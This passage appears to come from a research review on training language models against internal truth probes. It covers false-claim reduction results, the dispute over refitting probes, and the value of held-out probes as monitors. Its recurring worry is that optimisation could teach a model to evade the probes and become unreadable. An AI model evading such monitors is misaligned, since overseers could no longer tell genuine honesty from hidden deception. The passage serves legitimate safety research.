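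Prasad and colleagues worked on false claims, which are closer to what a truth probe is meant to detect. Their probes read a frozen copy of Gemma 3 12B and rewarded the model for correcting or retracting its own doubtful claims. With monitoring and best-of-32 selection, false claims fell by 58 percent, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. The number of checkable claims per response hardly changed (63.4, against 63.6 before), so the model had not just become vaguer, unlike the news summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. The reward probes also ranked repairs about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. However, the same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so the probes and the evaluation may share its errors. Prasad and colleagues accept that further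 optimization could still lead the model to evade the probes.

Researchers disagree about whether to refit probes during training. The undated post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues against it, because repeated refitting may produce models that no probe can read, while a frozen probe can probably be replaced afterwards. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is evidence for refitting. Its method refits the probes after every update and uses them as the only training signal. Scores rose on MASK, a test of honesty, and a new probe fitted after training was about as accurate as one fitted on the original model. Whether gradients pass through the probe may matter more. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Fel and colleagues in which a probe used in training stayed largely reliable as long as gradients did not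 pass through it.

A developer with several candidate probes also has to decide how many to use in training. Taking the minimum over all of them makes the reward harder to exploit but leaves none to check the result. The post's critics consider that check the main value of probes. They argue that if a model trained on its internals stops showing bad behaviour, only a detector that wasn't used in training can help tell real improvement from evasion. The post's author replies that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that no lie detector is yet trustworthy enough to be worth protecting no matter what. Holding some probes back is easy, but they are a useful check only if they make different mistakes from the probes in the reward.
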